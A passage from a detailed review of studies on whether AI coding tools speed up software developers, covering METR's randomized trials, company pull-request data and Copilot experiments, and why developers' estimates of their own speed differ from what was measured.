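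The interviews offer some support for the idea that the developers overestimated their speed because AI made the work feel easier. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that they got some value from it. The developers also rated the effort of each task on a scale from 1 to 5, but the researchers' discussion of effort relies on the interviews. Comparing the ratings between the two conditions would show whether tasks with AI felt easier. Showing that ease caused the overestimates would also require evidence that the developers who felt the largest drop in effort overestimated the most.

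The developers' time logs were accurate. If an hour with AI had simply felt like 40 minutes, developers who relied on their feelings would have logged too little time for those tasks, and the recordings would have revealed it. Ease must therefore have affected something else, such as how they remembered the work weeks later or how long they imagined it would have taken by hand, which is easy to overestimate when the work is tedious.

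Developers may also have left the time they spent waiting out of their estimates. Bloom says he used to lose much of what he gained from AI by opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished. He says he did this much less during the trial, when he was more conscientious. Screen recording probably discouraged such breaks in others too, but the recordings still show somewhat more idle time when AI was allowed.

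The time developers spent waiting for the AI was too short to explain the gap between their estimates and the measured times. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, a developer who knows the first figure and reports a 20% saving must think she spent 80 minutes, 39 fewer than she did. Based on the recordings, waiting accounts for only about 5 of those 39 minutes. If she also forgot the time she spent reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, she would overlook about 15 minutes in total and still think AI had made her slightly slower. Both figures may be too low for long tasks, however. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), written with early access to the study, reports that the labelled recordings leave out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns.

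Memory for striking successes could distort the estimate in a similar way. Anthony describes giving a model a dull job, such as documentation or unit tests, and getting it back finished in ten seconds. This is so satisfying that people try it on more and more of their work. Suppose AI saves a developer 40 minutes on each of two tasks and adds 15 minutes to each of eight others. She has lost 40 minutes overall, but the two successes are easier to remember than the eight small delays. No one has checked whether the METR developers remembered their tasks this way. Some clearly remembered failures too, such as the hour one developer described wasting.

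Anthony also mentions sunk costs. Someone who has spent half an hour trying to get usable code from a model may spend another half hour because giving up would mean admitting that the first was wasted. This would help explain why AI slowed the developers down, but it explains less well why they believed they had been faster, since they ought to remember an hour of failed prompting. Anthony recommends setting a limit of about ten minutes and then writing the code by hand.

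His explanations are more about other people than about himself. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), he was one of the four developers whom AI sped up, and he took 38% less time with it. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only ten tasks, five in each condition. But he may have been right that AI had helped him, and he was shocked to learn that it had slowed developers down on average.

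Participants in experiments sometimes say what they think the researchers want to hear. Bloom says he didn't believe METR wanted any particular result. If the other developers had the same impression, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain why they said they had been faster. Such a wish also wouldn't explain the experts' forecasts.

### Did the exit question measure beliefs about time?

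One retrospective question is a weak measure of what someone believes. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers may have been recalling work from well over a month earlier. The answer format could also confuse someone who was thinking in percentages. Newman writes that after each task with AI, developers also estimated the time saved, which would be much better evidence. But Becker and colleagues describe only the exit question, and their instructions for what to record after each task do not include such an estimate.

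The exact figure of 20% therefore deserves little confidence. The direction of the belief is much harder to dismiss, because the developers' advance forecasts for each task point the same way and do not have these weaknesses. The forecasts can't show what developers believed afterwards, but random errors in the exit answers would have had to move the average from about 0.84 to about 1.25. Anthony's account also fits the survey. He says he spent all his interviews talking about how much AI was speeding him up.

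The developers' behaviour is also consistent with the belief. They used AI on most of the tasks where they could, whereas a developer who noticed the slowdown and cared mainly about speed would have stopped. This is weak evidence, because people may knowingly accept slower work if it is more pleasant.

Perhaps the developers were reporting ease or value instead of time. The exit question mentions only time, and its examples are all about speed, but people don't always answer the question they are asked. A commenter on Bloom's post suggests that people may judge how productive a day was by how good they feel at the end of it. If so, the developers answered sincerely and the work may well have been more pleasant, but their answers would still be misleading as estimates of time.

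A more serious possibility is that the developers' estimates and the trial's result were both correct because they were based on different comparisons. Suppose a developer spends 119 minutes with AI on a bug fix and adds several tests that she would otherwise have skipped. Without AI, the fix alone would have taken her 100 minutes, and the fix and tests together would have taken 149. The trial would show a 19% increase because it compares the time spent on the task with and without AI. She can truthfully say that AI saved her 20% of the time compared with doing the same work by hand.

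To account for the whole gap, the typical task with AI would have to involve about 50% more work. The 47% increase in code per forecast hour is close to that, but it isn't statistically significant and may be padding. The researchers told Newman that when they read through the work, they saw little difference apart from a slight tendency towards more tests and comments. Some developers said they did more because they had AI. One said he would not have put so much effort into getting his Python tools right without it. Such extra work may explain part of the gap, but there is no good evidence that it explains most of it.

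## METR's repeat study and the effect of newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to track how AI's effect on developers changed as the tools improved. By then many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the older model behind Copilot. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned readers not to rely on them.

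The trial had 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new developers worked on a more varied set of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR kept the first trial's procedure but cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
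| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither group's result establishes that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed after the first trial is somewhat stronger. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between +19% in the first trial and −18% in the second at about 2.3 standard errors (p ≈ 0.02). But the +19% includes six developers who did not return, so part of the difference may be due to the change in participants.

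Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR considered the data too compromised to support posts claiming it had now found an 18% productivity boost.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR's main concern is that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay. If the developers who stayed away were the ones AI helps most, the trial measured its effect only on those it helps less. One developer from the first trial felt torn about returning because he wanted to help but also liked using AI. The lower pay probably kept developers away too, so the difficulty of recruiting them does not measure how useful AI had become.

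Among developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

In a hypothetical case, Sofia has ten tasks, and AI saves her a lot of time on two of them.

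| Tasks | Minutes per task without AI | Minutes per task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ordinary tasks | 50 | 48 |
| 2 tasks well suited to AI | 100 | 33 |
| All ten together | 600 | 450 |

Across all ten tasks, AI reduces her time by 25%. (METR's regression, which uses logarithms, would give about 22%.) If Sofia withholds the two well-suited tasks, the trial can measure only the 4% reduction on the other eight. That figure is correct for the tasks she submitted but understates the reduction across all her work. Random assignment can't correct this error because the withheld tasks are never randomized, and a larger trial would only estimate the 4% more precisely.

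Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose Sofia submits everything, and the coin flips put four ordinary tasks and one well-suited task in each condition. Her tasks average 45 minutes with AI and 60 without. If she abandons the well-suited task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average without AI falls to 50 minutes and the apparent saving falls from 25% to 10%. METR adjusts for the developers' forecasts, which would correct this if Sofia had predicted that the task would take 100 minutes, but not if she gave up because it turned out to be much harder than she had predicted.

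Agents also made time harder to log, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and some ran several agents at once. A trial that times one task after another can easily miss the time saved this way. Suppose a developer gives three agents a bug each. Each fix takes an hour from start to finish, as long as it would have taken her by hand, but she completes all three in 90 minutes. If she logs an hour for each, the trial shows no effect, although she has done three hours' work in half the time. If she divides the 90 minutes between the bugs, the trial shows a 50% reduction in time per bug.

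METR considers the logging problem less severe than the missing people and tasks. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Time saved by skipping tests would not show that developers did the same work faster.

### What METR believes and what the data show

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and probably saved them more time than METR estimated. It bases the first judgement on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The data alone are compatible with either large savings or a small slowdown.

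The belief that the estimates are too low depends on developers knowing roughly which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial, developers were too optimistic overall, but AI did worse on the tasks where they expected little from it. So AI probably saves more time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones, though perhaps much less than the developers imagined.

Developers who refuse to work without AI give up money, so their refusal is more informative than a casual remark about productivity. But it shows only that they prefer working with AI. Most developers in the first trial had the same preference, even though AI had slowed them down on average.

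A blogger used METR's published data to examine how much the effect varied. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% reduction in time across the whole sample. Weighting METR's two estimates by their precision gives almost the same figure, with an interval from roughly −17% to +5%.

TFD then separated the tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour less with AI. AI reduced the time on these tasks by 12%, compared with 5% on the others. One would expect this pattern if developers withheld the tasks that AI helps with most. But the evidence is weak, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no measure of uncertainty. The threshold also favours long tasks, since only tasks expected to take more than an hour without AI can meet it.

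TFD compared developers using a model that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so that a few lucky tasks distort it less. The largest estimated time saving for any developer was 25%.

TFD also roughly estimates the reduction in time across the full set of developers and tasks. Assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble the observed ones with the largest savings, it calculates a reduction of about 20%. These assumptions deliberately favour a large effect, and TFD does not present the figure as a best guess. The figure isn't an upper limit either, because the missing tasks may have been unlike any in the data. For example, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without has a reduction of 90%.

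### METR's search for other methods

METR listed six alternatives to its old design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, give everyone fixed tasks, or assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. It also planned to use observational data, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone. Each has drawbacks. Assigning each developer to one condition, for instance, would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up completely, so even fewer might volunteer. This design would also need many more people to detect the same effect.

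METR does not seem to have published results from a redesigned trial. The productivity work listed under *Featured Research* on its home page is a survey. METR has also tried to estimate time savings from records of what people asked their agents to do.

In that transcript study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. To estimate the time people spent, it counted every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. METR used a language model to estimate, from summaries of the sessions, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time people spent gave time savings of between 1.5× and 13×, depending on the person.

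Both parts of this ratio are doubtful. If someone spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing, little or none of that counts toward the measured time. The model's estimates were usually higher than human estimates for the same sessions, though typically within a factor of two or three. Several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, and all of their figures were lower than the calculated ones.

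The person with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. This supports the concern that timing tasks one at a time misses part of the effect, although data from seven people can't show that running more agents caused the savings. METR treats the ratios as a soft upper bound on real productivity gains, partly because people leave some of their work to other tools or do it by hand. A researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done.

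People also do things with AI that they would otherwise not have bothered with. A saving of ten hours on a dashboard nobody needed is not worth ten hours. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three quantities in a note on how people change their tasks when AI becomes available:

- Uplift on old tasks: how much faster AI makes the work a person would have done anyway.
- Uplift in value: how much more value the person produces after choosing new tasks.
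- Uplift on new tasks: how much longer the work a person now does would have taken without AI.

In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now completes four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

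The gap grows when AI saves more time. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures in METR's example become 67%, 200% and, for value, 124%. The researchers use the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has reduced the time it takes. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive the ordering of the three quantities from a model in which people divide a fixed amount of time between tasks to get the most value from it.

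That ordering holds only if people know which tasks AI speeds up, and the METR trials give reason to doubt that they do. But the distinction helps explain why trials and surveys produce such different numbers. When people are asked how much faster AI makes them, they probably think of what they did with it last week. The developers in METR's trials chose tasks knowing they might have to do them by hand, so their tasks fall somewhere between old and new.

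Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked separately how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3×, equivalent to 67% less time. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4× to 2×. Respondents should have given about the same answer to two of the value questions but did not, which suggests that they found them hard.

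The median respondent, looking back to March 2025, reported a 1.3× uplift in value for the period when METR was measuring a slowdown among its open-source developers. The two groups did different work, so both results can be right, but no one had measured the respondents' actual uplift. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least 10× on two or more questions. Two had public results of their work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the change in value.

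METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier perception gap, or they may have overcorrected for it. The sample is unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while a far larger share of its staff and their contacts did.

METR has also investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), that METR concluded AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Progress in AI also depends on computing power and on how many people work on it, so this figure can't be compared directly with the time a developer needs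 for a task. Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind the estimate.

### Pull requests at one company

With company records, researchers don't need to find people who will work without AI, because they can compare work from before and after people started using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

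Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may have contributed, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, her output grows by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then a factor of 1.25, which is 1.5 divided by 1.2.

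The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. This later gain is less certain, because a developer having a productive few months also accumulates more AI-written code. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI found increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

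All these estimates assume that, without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. The two groups' trends were similar before adoption, which supports the assumption, but someone may start using AI in the same month that they decide to work harder.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers who had to double a count apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to do it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of bug fixes grew faster than the total, but the researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

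Adopting AI increased output by 44% in projects created since 2022, while the estimate for older projects was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects, although the newer projects also used more modern technology. The company had set no limit on spending for AI tools, and the researchers regard it as an unusually favourable case.

The additional code doubled the average reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the count of reversals leaves out security flaws that nobody has noticed, and people were now reading a smaller share of the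 code.

### From code to releases

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026 and measured their output at several stages, from lines of code to releases (packaged versions that others can use). The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted completion tools, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work independently.

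| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They also matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and tested the method on coding tools without AI. Still, developers may adopt an agent because they are about to start a large project, which would increase their output anyway.

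Demirer and colleagues explain the falling multiples by the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. A simplified version with equal weights is:

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 corresponds to ρ = −3, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Raising X to 2.8 while H stays the same raises output to only 1.24, and even unlimited code could not raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for this illustration, but the limit would exist with other weights too.

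The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Neither the release figures nor the app figures cover software that companies write for internal use, and a release with one small fix counts as much as one with ten new features. The results therefore show that code volume greatly overstates the increase in finished software, but they do not establish how much more useful the software has become.

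Company data show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that after firms introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from about 7 to 10.5 days. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports no significant change in how fast firms completed the tasks and larger features in their planning systems. Individual developers may still have saved time writing code, but the finished code then waited longer for a reviewer.

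## Other productivity trials that recorded beliefs

Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In one of the first trials of Copilot, participants estimated a smaller gain than the trial measured. But few productivity trials have recorded participants' estimates of the tool's effect. Some recorded only whether people liked the tool or found it useful, and the largest used company records and reported no beliefs.

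Most of these trials tested completion tools from 2022 to 2024, so their speed figures are now mainly of historical interest. They can still show how well people judge a tool that clearly speeds them up, which the METR trial could not.

### The web-server trial of 2022

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Most participants lived in India or Pakistan, and the average coding experience was six years. The researchers randomly chose 45 participants to receive access to Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches.

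Every participant had to write a small web server in JavaScript that receives a request as text and returns either the requested file or an error code. The researchers measured the time from when a participant received the project to the first version that passed all 12 automatic tests. Participants could earn between $20 and $160, with more for finishing faster.

In each group, 35 people completed the task and the final survey. They averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Four people in the group without Copilot took more than 300 minutes each. Leaving them out would lower that group's average to less than 143 minutes and the reduction to at most about 50%, which is still large.

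Afterwards, Peng and colleagues asked participants who had used Copilot how much it had increased or reduced their productivity on the task. They showed the others a one-minute demonstration and asked how much Copilot would have helped. Both groups' answers averaged a 35% increase, which they call an underestimate compared with the measured 55.8%.

The two percentages are on different scales. Taking 55.8% less time means working 2.26 times as fast, a 126% increase in productivity, while a 35% increase in productivity means taking only 26% less time. Participants therefore underestimated the time saved by 30 percentage points. Some may have answered "35%" to mean 35% less time, since the paper also describes the question as asking how much faster they had been. In that case, they still underestimated the time saved, by 21 points.

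The developers with Copilot never found out how long the task would have taken them without it, and the job advertisement had told them to expect about an hour at most. A participant who took 71 minutes and believed Copilot had made them 35% more productive must have thought the task would otherwise have taken 96 minutes. People without Copilot needed 161 minutes on average, but 96 minutes was a reasonable guess for a job advertised as taking an hour.

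The evidence that these participants underestimated the time saved is much weaker than the evidence that the METR developers overestimated it. The participants' answer can be read as 26% or 35% less time, and both figures lie inside the confidence interval for the measured effect. By a rough calculation from that interval, the average belief was between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors from the measurement, compared with about five in the METR trial. Participants may have been about right, and the trial may have overstated the gain by chance.

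The people without Copilot had only watched a video, yet their average estimate was the same as that of people who had just used the tool. If the people who used it had noticed a large gain, their estimates should have been higher. Both groups probably answered from a general idea of what such a tool can do. However, with 35 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

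Using Copilot made participants value it more, although they did not claim a larger gain in speed than those who had not used it. The researchers asked for the highest monthly price at which people would still want to hear about its release. The average was $27.25 among those who had used it and $16.91 among the others, a statistically significant difference. Those who had used Copilot may have valued something other than speed, such as having less to look up or type.

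The 55.8% figure became far better known than the 35% one. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, identifies 55.8% as the most repeated productivity figure in its sources, although the figure comes from a single short exercise.

### Liking a tool without working faster

A smaller experiment from the same period found that people can strongly prefer an assistant that gives them no clear advantage. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, recruited 24 people, 23 of them students. Each did one short Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, a conventional tool that lists suggestions for the next word of code. The tasks were editing a table, collecting the links from a web page and drawing a graph. The researchers varied the order of tasks and tools and stopped people after about 20 minutes.

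Completed tasks took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.53). These averages exclude the five people who failed with Copilot and the two who failed with IntelliSense. If each failed task counts as 20 minutes and longer times are capped at 20 minutes, the published times average about 11.5 minutes with either tool.

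Even so, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, and 23 found it more helpful. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16, compared with 4.45 for IntelliSense. Only ten felt more confident about Copilot's code. Many said it gave them a starting point and saved them searches, while half found its code hard to understand or change. In three of the five failures, the participant had spent a long time debugging incorrect code from Copilot.

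Someone can prefer a tool without believing that it is faster, so these answers don't show a perception gap. Seven participants did mention that Copilot can save time, but the results include no average estimate of how much time it had saved them. The trial also had too few participants to rule out a real gain.

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among engineers doing their normal work at Microsoft in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned engineers who had never used Copilot to either start using it or continue without it for three weeks. A third group, made up of existing users, kept using it. The final analysis covers 35 new users, 29 people without Copilot and 42 existing users.

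Among the new users, average agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, and agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly. Company records showed no significant effect on the number of pull requests, the amount of code changed or the time spent in development tools.

The trial is too weak to show that the engineers believed in a benefit that didn't exist. About a quarter of the new users said they had never used the tool, and about a quarter of the comparison group had tried AI anyway. Many engineers also spent much of the three weeks in meetings, planning or on holiday. The measurements could easily have missed a modest gain in output. The researchers also tested the change in beliefs within each group instead of comparing the changes between groups, which makes less use of the random assignment.

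The diaries suggest that the engineers meant more than speed by "useful". Several used Copilot in place of web searches. One said that its suggestions were not always correct but sometimes led to better ideas. Others liked not having to write documentation and repetitive code. But one engineer complained that it constantly interrupted and slowed their work, and another, who had looked forward to trying it, noticed no effect. According to the paper's abstract, 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work, but in the results section the 84% is a share of the themes the researchers identified in written comments, and one comment could contain several themes.

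### Larger trials without estimates from developers

Two trials with more representative participants give a better idea of how much completion tools helped professional developers, but neither reports how much the developers thought the tools had helped.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested 96 Google software engineers in the summer of 2024. Half could use three AI features in their code editor: one completed code as they typed, one adapted pasted code to the code around it, and one changed code in response to a written request. Participants had to add a service that records messages from an imaginary product, and to update and pass the tests. The task involved ten existing files with 474 lines of code. Participants knew Google's tools but had never seen this code.

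The task took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without it. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI, the researchers estimated a 21% reduction in time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more (p = 0.086). An unadjusted comparison was significant (p = 0.038), so the statistical significance depends on the method of analysis. The researchers note that they were evaluating their own company's tools.

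After the task, the Google engineers filled in a questionnaire that took up to half an hour, but the paper does not report how much time they thought AI had saved. It is therefore unknown whether they would have overestimated the gain, as the METR developers did, or underestimated it.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments between 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to introduce Copilot. They randomly chose which developers got access first, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

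Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the share rose above 40% only after reminders five months later. A simple comparison of the groups would therefore be a poor measure of Copilot's effect on the people who used it. The researchers instead used instrumental variables, a method that scales up the difference between groups to account for low use. For example, suppose developers with access complete 10% more pull requests than the others, 40% of those with access use the tool, and nobody in the other group does. If the offer affects only those who use the tool, it raises their output by about 25%.

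Across the three companies, Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot increased completed pull requests by 26% (standard error 10.3 percentage points, 95% interval about 6% to 46%). The estimates for the individual companies were 27% at Microsoft and 18% and 54% at the other two, and only Microsoft's is statistically significant. The combined estimate gives more weight to weeks in which the groups differed most in their use of Copilot. Without this weighting, it falls to 19% and is no longer significant.

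Newer employees' output appeared to rise more, by 27% to 39% depending on the measure, compared with 8% to 13% for those who had been at Microsoft longer. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it is consistent with METR's finding that AI helped least on familiar work.

Taking 21% less time, as in the Google result, means working 1.27 times as fast. That would produce 27% more output if developers spent all their time on such tasks, which is close to the 26% increase in pull requests in this result. But developers spend much of the week on other things, so 26% more pull requests could require a much larger time saving on coding.

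Cui and colleagues took their outcomes from GitHub records and report no survey of beliefs. The developers' behaviour is only a rough guide to what they expected. Between 30% and 40% never tried Copilot during the experiments, although it was free to them. Cui and colleagues suspect that the reasons included personal preference and doubts about its quality. But when Butler and colleagues asked engineers why they had not tried it, more said they were too busy (17%) than that they didn't think it would work well (12%).

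### What goes along with feeling productive

If people can't observe how long a task would have taken without AI, their sense of being productive must come from something else. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of that sense in the usage records of Copilot's early testers. The study was not randomized and had no group without Copilot. The researchers, all at GitHub, emailed 17,420 users in early 2022 and matched 2,047 survey responses to the respondents' usage records.

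Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers averaged the ratings and compared this score with measures such as how many suggestions people saw, how many they accepted and how much of the accepted code was still there up to ten minutes later.

The best predictor was the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions a person accepted. It did better than any measure of whether the code survived. Someone who accepts a long suggestion and deletes it five minutes later has lost the time spent reading, using and removing it. If people judge by the pleasant moment of acceptance, they may still feel productive. This would fit the idea that METR's developers remembered successes better than delays.

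The correlation between acceptance rate and perceived productivity was only 0.24, which means acceptance rates account for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The researchers suggest that whether a suggestion survives in the code may also predict less well because the suggestion eventually becomes part of the program, and later changes to it have nothing to do with Copilot. The study did not randomize acceptance rates, so people with easier work may both accept more suggestions and feel more productive.

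Ziegler and colleagues studied perceived productivity because they considered developers expert judges of their own work. They did not measure whether Copilot made anyone faster. The METR trial has since given reason to doubt developers' judgment of a tool's effect, but the correlation doesn't depend on that judgment being accurate.

*Evolving with AI* (2026) also compares survey answers with editor logs, again without random assignment. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI tools had increased their productivity, and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. In the logs, the number of characters typed each month rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The AI users could have typed more because they were more productive or because they had more code to correct, and they may have been about to get busier anyway, so the logs don't show whether the respondents were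 right.

### Learning and later maintenance

Speed on the current task is only one of the effects a developer might misjudge. Two recent experiments measured effects that appear later.

In a trial for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn something new with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how AI affects skill acquisition, summarises their results. The developers with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it (p = 0.010) and did not complete the learning task significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but this comparison was not random because the developers chose how to use the tool.

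A developer in this position could judge the session correctly and still not notice having learned less. The code works, but nothing shows how much the developer would have learned by struggling with the task. As with time, the comparison requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. It may be even harder to make for learning, because most developers never take a test afterwards.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), by Borg and colleagues, tested whether AI makes code harder for other developers to understand and change. Some developers first extended a program with or without AI, and others later changed the resulting code by hand. The researchers found no clear difference in how long the later changes took. For code from people who used AI habitually, they estimated that these changes took 12.6% less time, with a 95% probability that the true figure was between 45% less and 33% more.

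The developers who made the later changes also rated how productive they had felt. Four experienced Java programmers gave scores of 4.9 or 5, close to the highest in the study. One of them had finished in 88 minutes and another in three hours, both working on code written without AI. Two people are weak evidence, but they illustrate why productivity ratings can't replace measured time. Each may have felt that the session went well, regardless of its length. The developers also rated their own productivity, not the effect of AI on the code they received, so their ratings can't show a gap between the believed and measured effects of AI.

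### When people overestimate and underestimate

The table compares the trials of speed and output. A blank cell means the published results do not include participants' average estimate of how much the tool had helped. The table omits the experiments on learning and maintenance because speed and output were not their main measures.

| Trial | Tool | Measured effect | Effect participants believed in | Direction of the gap |
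|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 56% less time | 35% more productive, or 26% less time | Underestimate |
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 10% less time on completed tasks, not significant | | |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | 26% more pull requests | | |
| Butler and colleagues | Copilot, 2023 | No significant change in output | | |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | 21% less time, not significant after adjustment | | |
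| METR | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time | 20% less time | Overestimate |

Only two of the six trials have both a measured effect and the participants' own estimate of it. The estimates were nearly the same, but the freelancers underestimated the effect of Copilot and the METR developers overestimated the effect of AI. Expressed as speed, the freelancers thought they had become 1.35 times as fast, compared with a measured 2.26. The METR developers thought they had become 1.25 times as fast, but they had slowed to 0.84 times their normal speed.

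One explanation is that people who can't observe a tool's effect give a moderately positive answer based on its reputation. They would then underestimate a tool that helps a lot and overestimate one that helps little or does harm. On this view, overestimates are most likely when experts work on code they know well, and underestimates when someone writes a small, self-contained program from scratch. Freelancers with and without Copilot gave identical answers, and the METR developers' forecast before they started was close to their estimate afterwards. Both findings support this explanation.

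People may also notice part of the effect and combine it with what they expected. This would also pull their estimates towards the middle, but people who had used a very helpful tool should then give higher estimates than people who had not. The web-server trial found no such difference, which is evidence against this explanation, though not decisive in a sample of 70.

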